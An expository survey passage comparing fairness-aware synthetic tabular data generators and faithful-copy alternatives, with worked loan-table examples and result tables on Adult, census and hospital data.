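A group's net error is the share of its people wrongly predicted positive minus the share wrongly predicted negative, and the error bias is group a's net error minus group b's. Both gaps keep their sign here. In the closest table with independent labels, the model wrongly approves 21.9% of group a and wrongly declines 6.3%, and the two figures are reversed in group b. The error bias is therefore 31 points, which is the whole gap on that table's own rows.

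They also proved that the result on the repaired table carries over to the original population, up to sampling error, if the repair changed only the labels. If it changed the features, this guarantee is lost. To test this, they built a simulated population from Adult with a gap of 13 points, drew training tables of 10,000 rows from it, and repaired them in two ways:

| Repair | Gap in the repaired table | Gap in predictions on the original population |
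|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.02 points | 6.1 points |
| Labels only, then correcting the model's error bias | 0.02 points | 1.3 points |
| Features, then correcting the model's error bias | 0.1 points | 10.7 points |

A decision tree trained on the unrepaired data had a gap of 13.8 points, so repairing the features removed less than a quarter of the gap. The experiment used only one repair method of each kind, but the pattern is what the theory predicts. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) found an even looser connection between discrimination in the data and in the classifiers trained on it. Of its four repaired datasets, Adult had the least discrimination, but its classifiers had the most.

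Newer work still has this problem. In *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026) describe a generator that draws the two groups in equal numbers but models each group's rows on the real data. This makes the groups equal in size but does not equalise their outcomes, although Nagesh et al. argue that it ensures demographic parity "by construction". The loan table already has 1,000 people in each group, and a perfect version of this generator would reproduce its 20-point gap. When they tested trained models on real data from three datasets, the lower selection rate averaged 70% of the higher one. That was better than earlier fair generators but short of the 80% threshold, and AUC was about 15 points below that of the strongest baselines. Some of the improvement in parity may come from weaker predictions.

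### Getting parity to reach real applicants

If the credit score is the model's only input, its parity gap is 40% of the difference between its approval rates for high and low scores. The gap closes only if the model doesn't use the score. To close the gap while still using the score, the model also needs the applicant's group as an input, or other columns that reveal it.

*Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) changes the labels but keeps the features. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald, who work for the synthetic data company MOSTLY AI, estimate each synthetic person's probability of a positive outcome, shift the disadvantaged group's probabilities until their distribution matches the other group's, and draw new labels from the adjusted probabilities. They contrast this with "naively fair" data, where only the share of positive labels is the same in each group.

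In the earlier example with evenly spread repayment probabilities, group b's probabilities are 0.2 lower than group a's, so matching them adds 0.2 to everyone in group b. A model trained on the resulting labels and given each applicant's group approves 62.5% of real applicants in both groups. Its accuracy on the real outcomes falls by 2.5 points, twice the smallest loss that parity requires, because the method closes the whole gap by raising group b's probabilities and leaves group a's unchanged. If the model isn't given the group and no other column reveals it, it approves 75% of group a and 50% of group b, which is the same 25-point gap as before the repair.

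Krchova and colleagues trained four kinds of model on their synthetic data and tested them on real people. They averaged the parity gap over 101 cut-offs between 0 and 1. These are the results for XGBoost, a common form of gradient boosting, with sex as the protected attribute:

| Correction | Adult: gap | Adult: AUC | Dutch census: gap | Dutch census: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 points | 0.920 | 29.1 points | 0.911 |
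| Half | 9.4 points | 0.911 | 14.2 points | 0.901 |
| Full | 1.3 points | 0.889 | 1.8 points | 0.862 |

Half the correction removed about half the gap but caused less than a third of the full loss of AUC, so the first half also reduced predictive utility less than the second. The method requires a generator that reproduces the real distribution well and a final model that predicts the outcome about as well as the generator does.

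Another approach is to stop the generator from passing on any information about group. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, cut every path from the protected attribute to the outcome in nine generators. They measured fidelity by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, averaged over all pairs of columns. The cut changed this by only 0.004, but lowered the trained models' AUC by about 0.15 on average. With the diffusion generators, the gap on Adult fell from 15.9 points to 2.5 because the models had learned nothing useful about income, and their AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.493, no better than chance.

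Fidelity barely moved partly because the score averages over so many pairs of columns. A table with 15 columns has 105 pairs, so changing one of them by 0.1, as parity does on the loan table, raises the average by about 0.001. For a lender, the few pairs that include repayment matter far more than the rest.

### Which rows to score

The parity gap has to be measured on real rows to show how a model would treat actual applicants, because a gap measured on synthetic rows shows only whether the generator met its specification. Golob and colleagues use real held-out people because a generator could otherwise score well by producing data for a fairer population than the real one. *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* (2026) reports fairness in the synthetic distribution and in trained models separately, along with the KL divergence from the real data.

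In their 2026 survey of generated data, Zhang and colleagues found that only two of seven representative studies of tabular generators tested fairness. They recommend adding parity and equalised odds to the usual test, which trains a model on synthetic data and scores it on real data.

Measuring a model's gap on both synthetic and real rows is still useful. If the generator changed only the labels, the two gaps should be close, apart from sampling error. A small gap on synthetic rows and a large one on real rows suggests that the generator has altered the features, so they no longer match those of real applicants. The analyst also needs AUC or a similar measure on the same real people, to check that a small gap isn't just the result of poor prediction.

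## Generators built to optimise fairness and utility together

An organisation that publishes a synthetic table rarely controls who trains models on it. Designers of fair generators see this as the main reason to repair the data at the source, since one repair benefits every later user, including those unfamiliar with fairness criteria such as demographic parity. A generator can also supply extra training rows when real records are scarce. *FairGAN* introduced one of the earliest fair generators in 2018 and set four requirements. The synthetic table should resemble the real one, and nothing in it should reveal a person's group. Models trained on it should predict real outcomes accurately and select real people from each group at the same rate.

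The credit score example showed that a fair table doesn't guarantee fair models. The designers' argument also depends on choosing the fairness criterion that later users will need, and nearly all designers have chosen parity.

### Older designs and a direct successor

FairGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which neural networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into rows, a discriminator tries to tell those rows from real ones, and the generator improves by fooling it. FairGAN adds another discriminator, which looks at a synthetic row without its group column and guesses the group. The generator receives a group as input and has to write a row that looks real for that group but doesn't give the group away. It minimises

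V₁ + λV₂

where V₁ is high when the realism discriminator spots synthetic rows, V₂ is high when the group discriminator guesses correctly, and λ sets the balance.

FairGAN trains an autoencoder before training its generator and discriminators together, because a basic generative adversarial network can't learn to generate discrete values such as job titles. The autoencoder learns to compress real rows and reconstruct them, and its decoder then turns the generator's output into rows. Because the decoder has learned from the biased table, FairGAN keeps adjusting it during the fairness training.

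This objective is closely related to the one in the preceding section, which added mutual information to a weighted KL divergence. With optimal discriminators, V₁ would depend only on the distance between the real and synthetic tables, measured by a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and V₂ would depend on the same kind of distance between the two groups' synthetic rows. When the groups are the same size, this second distance equals the mutual information between group and row. Actual discriminators are not optimal, so V₂ may be low only because the group discriminator is weak.

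Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, dropped the group discriminator and penalised the parity gap directly. In the first phase, their generator trains only for realism, against a critic that gives each row a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, which makes training more stable. In the second phase, it continues with the loss

−(critic's average score) + λ_f × (advantaged group's positive rate − disadvantaged group's positive rate)

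where both rates come from the current batch of synthetic rows. The penalty involves only the labels, so this design aims for independent labels, whereas FairGAN aims for independent rows. The penalty also keeps its sign. Once the rates are equal, the generator can lower its loss further by favouring the disadvantaged group, and only the critic's score holds it back. Too large a λ_f could therefore reverse the gap.

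DECAF, also from 2021, starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which columns influence which others. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data* (Sarmin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) explains that DECAF gives each column its own generator, which takes that column's causes as inputs, and fills in each row in causal order. To make the data fair, the designer cuts chosen links after training, when DECAF generates the data, so that a column no longer depends on one of its causes.

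In the credit score example, the result depends on which link the designer cuts. Group influences the score and the score influences repayment, but group has no direct effect on repayment, so forbidding a direct effect would change nothing, including the 20-point gap in the labels. Cutting the link from group to score makes the rows independent of group. Cutting the link from score to repayment also equalises the labels, but leaves a lender unable to predict repayment from the score. Sarmin and colleagues object that removing links can make the data unrealistic, and that the method needs an accurate graph, which is hard to draw for a table with many interrelated columns.

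Sarmin and colleagues' generator, PF-WGAN, closely resembles TabFairGAN but adds a privacy penalty to the parity penalty. Each penalty has its own weight, and both are applied only after the generator has trained for a while on realism alone. When Sarmin and colleagues applied the penalties from the start, the generator produced private and fair rows that were less realistic. Training was also unstable, partly because the parity penalty divides by the number of people from each group in a batch, which can be zero.

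Decision trees trained on PF-WGAN's synthetic rows and tested on real ones reached 71.5% or 75.8% accuracy on Adult, depending on the version of the privacy penalty, compared with 76.7% for TabFairGAN and 81.5% for real training data. The evidence on fairness is weak. Disparity was measured in the synthetic table, not in the models' predictions, and PF-WGAN had the smallest disparity of the generators on two of the four datasets, although the paper's introduction gives the number as three. The scale of the disparity measure is also unclear, because the paper reports 0.07 for the real Adult table, where the labels have a gap of about 0.20.

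### Using a language model's own probabilities

The older designs protect one outcome from one protected attribute at a time. A user whose generator corrects the link between sex and income needs a new generator to predict education without racial disparity. Li and colleagues built two generators, UDF-DPO and UDF-MIX, to protect every pair of outcome and protected attribute at once.

Both start from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, trained to write table rows as text, such as "age is 20", one column after another. The model assigns a probability to each value it might write. This is useful because mutual information is normally hard to estimate in a table with many columns. Here the designer can read off how much each row contributes to it. For a row with protected attributes s and outcome columns d, UDF-DPO calculates

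reward = −log(Q(d | s) / Q(d))

where Q is the generator's distribution. The reward is low when knowing the group makes the outcome easier to predict. On the loan table, a repayer in group a has a reward of −log(0.6/0.5), or −0.18, and a defaulter in group a has −log(0.4/0.5), or +0.22. In group b these are reversed. The average over all rows is −0.020, which is the table's mutual information with a minus sign.

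UDF-DPO generates a batch of rows, calculates their rewards and pairs the rows at random. It keeps the pairs whose rewards differ by more than a set threshold and marks the row with the higher reward as preferred. Direct preference optimisation, a method developed for training chatbots on people's preferences, then makes the preferred rows more likely, while β controls how far the model may move from its original distribution. The program generates a new batch from the adjusted model and repeats the process, typically for five rounds. On the loan table, this would make defaulters in group a and repayers in group b more common. If the repayment rates became equal, every reward would be zero and no pair would pass the threshold. (The algorithm printed in the paper's appendix omits the minus sign, which would favour the more biased rows, but the main text has it.)

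UDF-DPO needs a new training run for each value of β. UDF-MIX instead leaves GPT-2 unchanged and mixes its ordinary output with output that does not depend on the group, as in the mixture in the preceding section. A small network sets the mixing weight for each group and each β. Li and colleagues trained this network on 1,000 values of β in about 65 seconds, compared with 400 seconds for a single UDF-DPO run. A user can then choose β when generating the data.

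To test whether one repair could serve several uses, they trained neural networks on synthetic versions of Adult to predict either income or education. The older generators had been set up to protect only income from sex. Here are the results for education, with race as the protected attribute:

| Training data | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 69.8% | 7.3 points |
| GPT-2 generator without fairness | 67.6% | 7.1 points |
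| TabFairGAN | 68.4% | 8.1 points |
| DECAF | 57.5% | 9.3 points |
| UDF-DPO, β = 0.1 | 66.3% | 2.0 points |
| UDF-MIX, β = 0.1 | 66.3% | 3.4 points |

This is good evidence that a repair aimed at one pair of columns may not help with another pair, and that a broader repair can. It doesn't show that the older generators do poorly at the task they were built for.

β is less convincing as a control over the balance between fairness and utility. A higher β should mean less fairness, but with UDF-MIX the education gap was 3.4 points at β = 0.1, 8.0 at β = 1 and 3.5 at β = 10. The standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, so some of this variation is noise, but a user couldn't rely on β to produce a particular gap. With UDF-DPO, raising β from 1 to 10 hardly changed the income gap.

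The results on a table of credit applications are mixed. With race as the protected attribute, models trained on DECAF's data predicted approval with 85.9% accuracy and a gap of 2.2 points. UDF-DPO reached 80.1% with a gap of 17.1 points at β = 1, and 70.4% with a gap of 5.5 points at β = 0.1. For UDF-MIX, the printed results at β = 1 and β = 10 exactly match those for income on Adult, including the standard deviations. That looks like a copying error, so these figures can't be used to judge UDF-MIX on credit data. Li and colleagues don't state whether they tested any of their models on real rows.

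### Changing the labels in a decision tree

*TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of questions until each row reaches a final group called a leaf. The generator fills the first column with values drawn at random from the real column. For each later column, it fits a tree that predicts the column from the earlier ones, sends every synthetic row down the tree, and draws a value from the real values in the leaf where the row lands. It generates the features first, then the protected attribute, then the outcome.

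Only the tree for the outcome involves fairness. Labelling each leaf with the majority outcome of its members makes the tree a classifier with a parity gap. The program calculates how much flipping each leaf's label would narrow that gap and reduce accuracy.

For example, take two leaves from the loan table, both labelled as repayers:

| Members of the leaf | Share who repaid | Gap closed by flipping | Accuracy lost |
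|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from group a, 20 from group b | 55% | 6 points | 0.5 points |
| 60 from group a, 40 from group b | 90% | 2 points | 4 points |

Flipping the first leaf lowers group a's positive rate by 8 points and group b's by 2. It also reduces the number of correct labels in the leaf from 55 to 45, out of 2,000 people overall. The program flips leaves in order of how much of the gap they close relative to the accuracy they lose, so it would start with this one, and it stops when the tree's gap is gone.

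An outright flip would be crude, so TabFairGDT changes the probability p of a positive outcome in each chosen leaf to

(1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p)

With λ = 0.3, a leaf probability of 0.8 becomes 0.62. With λ = 0.5 it becomes 0.5, and with λ = 1 the two outcomes swap probabilities, giving 0.2. (The paper gives 0 for λ = 1, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The generator trains in one stage, and the designer can change λ without refitting the trees.

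The new probabilities depend on a person's features and not on their group, so a model can learn the change without knowing anyone's group. The closest fair table lacks this advantage. The result resembles Menon and Williamson's rule for a lender who can't see the protected attribute, and it too harms some members of the group it is meant to help. The 20 members of group b in the first leaf become less likely to get a loan.

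Panagiotou and colleagues gave each generator two thirds of a real table, trained a gradient boosting model on the synthetic rows, and tested it on the remaining third of the real rows. They did this three times with a different third held out, and set the methods for maximum fairness. Besides TabFairGAN, the main competitor was TabularARGN, a commercial generator from MOSTLY AI that matches the two groups' outcome probabilities. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the parity gap in points. (Adult appears in a later table.)

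| Dataset | Real records | TabFairGDT | TabularARGN | TabFairGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.896, 18.8 | 0.873, 6.2 | 0.887, 14.4 | 0.883, 16.3 |
| Income, Utah | 0.889, 19.6 | 0.870, 12.8 | 0.874, 13.6 | 0.840, 8.6 |
| Income, Alabama | 0.857, 11.1 | 0.844, 6.6 | 0.838, 3.8 | 0.822, 2.5 |
| KDD census | 0.948, 4.6 | 0.935, 2.0 | 0.934, 3.5 | 0.827, 18.1 |
| Bank marketing | 0.931, 3.8 | 0.919, 2.5 | 0.911, 1.9 | 0.716, 7.1 |

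TabFairGDT did well, but not as well as the paper suggests. The paper calls it the only method to improve fairness on the Dutch census, but its results show smaller improvements for several others. Across the six datasets, including Adult, TabFairGDT had a smaller gap than TabularARGN on three and a larger one on the other three. TabFairGAN was erratic, and made the gap larger than in the real data on the KDD census and the bank data, where positive outcomes are rare.

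According to the paper's notation, the tested model didn't use the protected attribute. This may have worsened TabularARGN's results, because its kind of repair depends on the model having access to the group or inferring it.

At its fairest setting, TabFairGDT cut the parity gap by an average of 48% and lowered AUC by an average of 1.9%, relative to real training data. One likely reason the rest of the gap remained is that TabFairGDT closes the gap of its own decision tree, whereas the gradient boosting model learns a somewhat different rule from the same rows.

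TabFairGDT's synthetic rows were also unusually realistic. A classifier trained to tell them from real ones had an AUC of 0.54, close to chance, compared with 0.60 for TabularARGN and 0.83 for TabFairGAN. On Adult, every neural generator in the comparison produced some impossible rows, such as men recorded as wives. TabFairGDT avoided this because it generated each person's sex to fit the other columns. It took about one second to learn and generate a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns on an ordinary processor. TabularARGN took 11 seconds and TabFairGAN took 72.

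### Seeking independence when the task is unknown

TabFairGDT repairs only one outcome, so the data owner has to know which column users will predict. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* describes FLIP, a generator for data owners who don't know this. FLIP is designed to make the whole row independent of the protected attribute while satisfying differential privacy.

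It works on latent vectors, the lists of numbers into which an autoencoder compresses each row. In the first phase, the autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct rows accurately. Its batches contain the two groups in equal numbers, and a penalty pushes the groups in its output towards equal size. The second phase minimises

D(vectors after phase one, current vectors) + λ · D′(vectors for group a, vectors for group b)

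where D and D′ measure how different two sets of vectors are. The first term preserves what the autoencoder has learned, the second makes the groups look alike, and λ sets the balance. FLIP applies similar penalties to the decoder's output. Finally, a diffusion model learns to turn random noise into latent vectors, which the decoder converts into rows.

FLIP compares the groups by how the network's activations vary together within each one. Matching these patterns is weaker than requiring independence, because two distributions can have the same pattern and still differ in other ways.

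FLIP protects privacy by adding noise to the autoencoder's training updates. Because the batches are balanced, records from the smaller group appear more often, which gives each one more influence and so requires more noise. FLIP calculates the noise each group needs and combines the results into one level for the whole batch.

The experiments used Adult, the Dutch census and the income data from Utah and Alabama. The main fairness measure was how often a classifier wrongly guesses a person's group from the other columns of the synthetic table. The utility measure was the AUC, on held-out real rows, of models predicting the usual outcome. The table below gives the average change in both measures relative to real data.

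| Generator | Error in guessing the group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FLIP, ε = 3 | +68% | −10.4% |
| FLIP, no privacy guarantee | +67% | −10.5% |
| TabularARGN, ε = 3 | +13% | −6.1% |
| PreFair, ε = 3 | +26% | −15.6% |
| TabFairGAN, no privacy guarantee | +7% | −5.4% |

PreFair is a 2023 generator that combines differential privacy with a causal model. FLIP hid group membership far better than the others but lost more AUC than TabularARGN or TabFairGAN. Adding the privacy guarantee made almost no difference to either average, but it weakened the fairness training on the Adult dataset at low values of λ.

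A group column filled in at random would also score well on this measure, because nobody could guess its values. The researchers therefore also had a classifier infer each synthetic person's group from the features, then checked whether clusters in the data still separated the inferred groups. On this test, FLIP's data scored 21% better than the real data with privacy and 27% better without, whereas TabFairGAN's scored 9% worse.

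FLIP and the other generators were also compared on the Adult dataset with each column in turn as the outcome to predict. FLIP generally had smaller disparities than the others for columns such as marital status, age and working hours. For income, it was merely competitive, and only at high values of λ. These results make FLIP more attractive to a data owner who can't foresee how people will use a table than to a bank that knows its users will predict repayment.

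If the whole row is independent of the protected attribute, the data will also contain some impossible rows. For example, when relationship status doesn't depend on sex, the data labels men as wives at the same rate as women. The paper suggests that users who mind this remove such columns beforehand.

### Prompting a language model with a few records

The generators described so far all train on a full table. In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) instead gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a prompt containing 200 of the 418,640 patient records in their hospital dataset, MIMIC-IV. In the prompt, they named race as the sensitive attribute, age and gender as confounders, and whether a patient stayed more or less than four days as the outcome. They then asked for new, varied records that matched the examples in their distributions and in "causal fairness". GPT-4o wrote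 100 records at a time.

This method relies only on the wording of the prompt and the choice of examples. It has no loss function, no training stage and no parameter for balancing fairness and utility, so it does not optimise anything in the mathematical sense.

The researchers trained a gradient boosting model on the synthetic records and tested it on real patients:

| Training data | AUC | Parity gap |
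|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.851 | 6.5 points |
| DECAF | 0.816 | 1.2 points |
| CLLM, an earlier prompting method | 0.639 | 2.4 points |
| FairTabGen | 0.644 | 0.1 points |

The tiny fairness gap is much less impressive given the AUC of 0.644. Models trained on DECAF's data were nearly as fair and far better at distinguishing long stays from short ones, although DECAF had much more real data to learn from.

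Nagesh and colleagues emphasise FairTabGen's high precision (0.905) and recall (0.969), which are hard to reconcile with the AUC. If all the figures came from the same test patients, at least three quarters of those patients would have to be positive cases. But then the model trained on real records, with a reported precision of 0.701 and recall of 0.647, couldn't have had an AUC above about 0.68. So at least some of the figures must measure different things.

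The sample of 200 is also a problem. About 18% of the patients in the real data are Black, so a random sample would include about 36 of them. A rate based on 36 people can have a standard error of 8 points, which is larger than the 6.5-point gap the method is meant to correct.

Errors in the sample matter because language models copy them. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave four open models 20 to 100 example records and varied how skewed the examples were. When a larger share of the examples described Black people, the share in the generated tables rose roughly in proportion. The effect grew with the number of examples, because the models relied more on the prompt and less on their training.

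The same happened with the link between group and outcome. In one experiment on Adult, the researchers kept men's chance of a high income at 50% in the examples and varied women's. In the generated table, the rate for women followed the prompt and the rate for men stayed near 50%. The researchers had explicitly requested equal numbers of men and women in the prompt, so balancing group sizes didn't prevent the skew in outcomes.

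Recasens and colleagues also tested a pattern that checking sex and race separately would miss. They raised the share of high earners among Black women and white men and lowered it among white women and Black men, which can leave the overall rates by sex and by race much the same. The generated tables reproduced this pattern.

Random sampling can skew the examples in a prompt. When Recasens and colleagues repeatedly drew 80 real records from COMPAS, the difference in outcome rates between African-American defendants and everyone else ranged from about −35 to +11 points in 95% of the samples. Someone who contributes examples to a shared prompt could also skew them on purpose. The researchers reduced the disparities from such attacks by rebalancing the examples or adding instructions, but no single defence controlled all the fairness measures without some loss of utility.

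A stronger model may not solve the problem, since the largest of the four, with 70 billion parameters, copied the link between sex and income most closely. Close copying would be desirable if the examples were a good sample of a fair population, and it makes the choice of examples the main fairness decision in this kind of generator.

### How the designs compare

The Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute and income as the outcome, is the closest thing to a common test. Li and colleagues predicted income with a neural network, while Panagiotou and colleagues used gradient boosting.

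| Training data | Neural network: AUC | Neural network: gap | Boosting: AUC | Boosting: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.905 | 19.8 points | 0.926 | 17.8 points |
| GPT-2 generator without fairness | 0.894 | 17.3 points | | |
| FairGAN | 0.744 | 6.3 points | | |
| TabFairGAN | 0.834 | 4.2 points | 0.830 | 4.3 points |
| DECAF | 0.868 | 1.1 points | | |
| UDF-DPO, β = 1 | 0.860 | 9.0 points | | |
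| UDF-MIX, β = 0.1 | 0.864 | 6.0 points | | |
| TabularARGN | | | 0.901 | 7.1 points |
| TabFairGDT | | | 0.906 | 7.8 points |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. The prediction models differ, only the boosting results are known to come from real test rows, and each generator has its own setting for balancing fairness and utility. Comparing each generator with the real records in the same half is safer. TabFairGDT closed 56% of the gap and lost 2.0 points of AUC, while UDF-MIX closed 70% and lost 4.1. Two separate teams ran TabFairGAN and got closely matching results, which is reassuring. FLIP, PF-WGAN and FairTabGen don't appear because their studies used other measures of fairness or another dataset.

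Most of the recent designs offer a better compromise between fairness and utility than the older adversarial networks. UDF-MIX had about the same fairness gap as FairGAN but an AUC 12 points higher. TabFairGDT and TabularARGN had somewhat larger gaps than TabFairGAN but preserved far more predictive utility, and they did not increase the gap on any of the six datasets.

DECAF has the smallest gap in the table and a higher AUC than UDF-MIX, which seems to contradict this. But the network trained on its data was right about only 76.0% of people, and predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. The AUC shows that the network ranked people well, but it probably predicted a high income for very few of them, or often for the wrong ones. If it predicted a high income for very few, the gap would stay small but the model would be of little use for decisions. Accuracy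 was 82.1% with UDF-MIX and 84.1% with real records.

DECAF's results elsewhere are just as uneven. It did well on credit approval and hospital data, but a 2022 replication study reported that it did little to reduce unfairness. On the hospital data, the parity gap was smaller with DECAF's data than with real records, but changing only a patient's recorded race altered the model's predictions more than twice as much.

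A small parity gap doesn't guarantee fairness by other criteria. On Adult, Li and colleagues also measured violations of equalised odds. The largest difference between the groups' error rates was 11.2 points for the network trained on real records and 19.3 points with TabFairGAN's data. A hospital or employer that needed equal error rates would have been better off with the real records. UDF-DPO at β = 1 reduced the difference to 5.7 points, so fairness-aware generators don't always increase it, but a user unfamiliar with fairness methods has no way to tell which kind of table they have received.

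The five studies from 2025 compared their generators mainly with other generators, though Nagesh and colleagues also tried reweighing and similar methods. The largest omission is that none of the five tried adjusting the outputs of a model trained on real records. Cruz and Hardt had found in 2023 that this matched or beat the alternatives they tested.

Earlier results on Adult suggest that the omission matters. UDF-MIX left a gap of 6.0 points and lost 2.0 points of accuracy, while Zhao and Gordon's moderate adversary, which used the real records, left a gap of 3.2 points and lost 0.9 points of accuracy. The comparison is rough because the data splits and networks differ. A data owner who can't release the real records may have to accept the larger loss, but the published experiments don't show how much of it comes from building fairness into the generator.

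## The view that data should stay faithful and fairness should come later

An organisation that publishes a synthetic table can't foresee everything people will do with it. One lender may want equal approval rates and another equal opportunity, while a regulator may want to measure how unequal past lending was. If the generator has removed the 20-point gap from the loan table, the first lender may benefit, but the regulator can't use the table to measure that gap. Some researchers therefore want generators to copy the real distribution as closely as possible and leave fairness corrections to whoever trains or deploys a model.

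Part of their case is that a user can apply any repair to a faithful table, but nobody can recover the original repayment rates from a table in which the generator has equalised them. A repair that improves fairness by one criterion can also worsen it by another, as TabFairGAN's did when it widened the differences in error rates on the Adult dataset.

A generator that only copies can still be unfair, because it may copy some groups less well than others.

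### Equal loss for every group

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, turn this idea into a definition. They borrow the legal term "disparate impact" but apply it to the usefulness lost when synthetic data replace real data. A group's loss is the utility of the real data minus the utility of the synthetic data, both measured on real test records from that group. A generator has no disparate impact if, for every pair of groups k and s,

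|loss for k − loss for s| ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. Utility can be the closeness of the two distributions or the performance of a model trained on the data.

Suppose a model trained on the real loan records has an AUC of 0.80 in group a and 0.75 in group b, and a model trained on synthetic records has 0.79 and 0.70. The loss is 1 point in group a and 5 points in group b, so the disparity is 4 points. The 5-point difference between the groups on real data doesn't count towards the disparity, because the generator didn't cause it.

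A perfect copy has zero loss for every group, so it passes the test even at τ = 0, and fairness and fidelity no longer conflict. A table built for demographic parity can fail the same test. If group b makes up a tenth of borrowers, the closest table whose labels are independent of group changes 2% of group a's rows and 18% of group b's, a disparity of 16 percentage points.

A generator can meet this definition by being equally bad for everyone, so an analyst has to look at the size of the losses as well as the differences between them. The definition also assumes the real table is accurate. If staff recorded some of group b's repayers as defaulters, a perfect copy preserves those errors and still counts as fair.

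### Why a generator copies some groups less well

Andrey and colleagues study generators that first choose which dependencies between columns to model, then estimate the necessary rates from the real table. MST, one of the simplest, arranges the columns in a tree, so each column depends directly on at most one other. PrivBayes allows more dependencies, up to a limit set by the privacy budget. AIM repeatedly picks a combination of columns that its current model fits badly, measures it with added noise, and refits the model.

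One source of unequal errors is that MST's tree can't represent an outcome that depends on two columns jointly. If repayment depends on income and job type together in group b, but only on income in group a, MST will tend to copy group b less well, however many rows group b has.

Rates for small groups are also harder to estimate. A repayment rate of 40% has a standard error of 1.5 points in a sample of 1,000 people and 4.9 points in a sample of 100. Privacy noise adds to the error. To release a single count at ε = 0.1, a standard method adds or subtracts about 10 people on average, which moves the rate by 1 point in the larger group and 10 points in the smaller one. The effect on a whole table is less predictable. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro found in 2022 that private generators can either amplify or reduce imbalances between groups, depending on the method.

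To separate these causes, Andrey and colleagues invented distributions over six yes-or-no columns, one of which recorded the group. They drew ten random versions and sampled 40,000 records from each. They then cut one group from half of the records to a tenth, made it more complex by having one column depend on three others instead of two, or did both.

When one group was small, every generator copied it less well. PrivBayes with a very weak privacy guarantee had a disparity of at most 1 point in every version, but even this small disparity always disadvantaged the minority. When the groups were the same size and differed only in complexity, MST nearly always copied the more complex group less well.

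The two disadvantages also compounded each other. AIM without privacy noise coped with the complex group when it made up half of the records, but when the group was both complex and small, the disparity was larger than small size alone had caused. Andrey and colleagues suspect that AIM chose dependencies that suited the majority and were too simple for the minority. If so, a generator can misrepresent a group that it is capable of representing correctly, because most of the rows it learns from belong to the majority.

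### Results on census data, and one generator per group

The same researchers then used census records for about 490,000 people in the five most populous US states, with income as the outcome. White people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one. They also tried a simple remedy: training a separate generator for each combination of race and sex. This needs hardly any extra privacy budget, because each person's record goes into only one generator. They used 1% of the budget to measure the group sizes.

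Each cell below gives the result for white men, then for Black men. The error is the total variation between the real and synthetic distributions, averaged over all pairs of columns. The AUC loss is the drop in AUC on real people's records when a gradient boosting model is trained on synthetic records instead of real ones. All figures are in points.

| Generator | Error, one generator | Error, one per group | AUC loss, one generator | AUC loss, one per group |
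|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 2.9, 8.6 | 2.6, 8.1 | 1.2, 2.0 | 1.4, 2.6 |
| AIM, ε = 100 | 2.7, 11.0 | 1.4, 2.9 | 0.9, 1.4 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 5.7, 16.1 | 5.6, 10.8 | 2.2, 2.5 | 2.2, 3.8 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 100 | 3.9, 14.3 | 3.2, 6.9 | 1.5, 2.2 | 0.9, 3.4 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.9, 16.3 | 5.6, 16.4 | 7.9, 8.0 | 7.3, 16.7 |
| MST, ε = 100 | 7.6, 16.0 | 4.8, 6.9 | 7.9, 8.0 | 7.3, 16.3 |

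Every generator reproduced the data on Black people less accurately than the data on white people. Some of that difference would appear even with a perfect generator. Chance differences between two random samples shrink with the square root of the sample size, so they are about three times as large in a group with a tenth as many rows. But chance can't explain most of the error for Black men, because separate generators often cut it by more than half.

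Privacy noise doesn't explain it either. With a single generator, AIM's error for Black men rose when the privacy guarantee was weaker, and reached 12.0 points with no noise. Training separate generators without noise reduced it to 3.0 points. The more likely cause is AIM's choice of which columns to model together.

At ε = 1, separate generators do not reliably outperform a single generator. Andrey and colleagues write that they do worse in this range, but that is too sweeping. With PrivBayes, separate generators still reproduced the data for Black men much better, although with MST that improvement disappeared.

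Copying the data more accurately didn't always improve predictions. At ε = 100, separate MST generators more than halved the copying error for Black men but doubled their AUC loss. Andrey and colleagues think the separate generators missed information that the income model needed and that a single generator learns from everyone's data. Separate generators succeeded most clearly with AIM, cutting the AUC loss for Black women from 1.4 points to 0.5 at ε = 100.

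MST also illustrates the weakness in the definition. With a single generator, white and Black men lost almost exactly the same AUC, about 8 points, so MST would pass a strict test between those two groups despite this loss. White women lost more than 10 points.

### Correcting models trained on private tables

A generator that copies every group equally well still reproduces the original gap in repayment. The case for faithful data therefore depends on a later correction that works on synthetic data, including data with privacy noise. In their July 2026 benchmark, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested whether such corrections work. They used AIM and MST to make private copies of four datasets (Adult, COMPAS, census income data from Utah and a simulated table with known bias) at 12 privacy levels from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20. They then trained three kinds of classifier on these copies and tried eight fairness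 methods, of which three change the data, two change the training and three change the outputs.

With AIM, the corrections usually helped. Compared with an uncorrected model trained on the same private table, the gap in true positive rates among real people fell by 11.9 points on average, and the parity gap fell by 8.8 points. Each gap shrank in about three quarters of roughly 21,000 comparisons. But the accuracy gap between groups grew by an average of 2.0 points, so a user who cares most about equal accuracy would often have done better with the uncorrected model.

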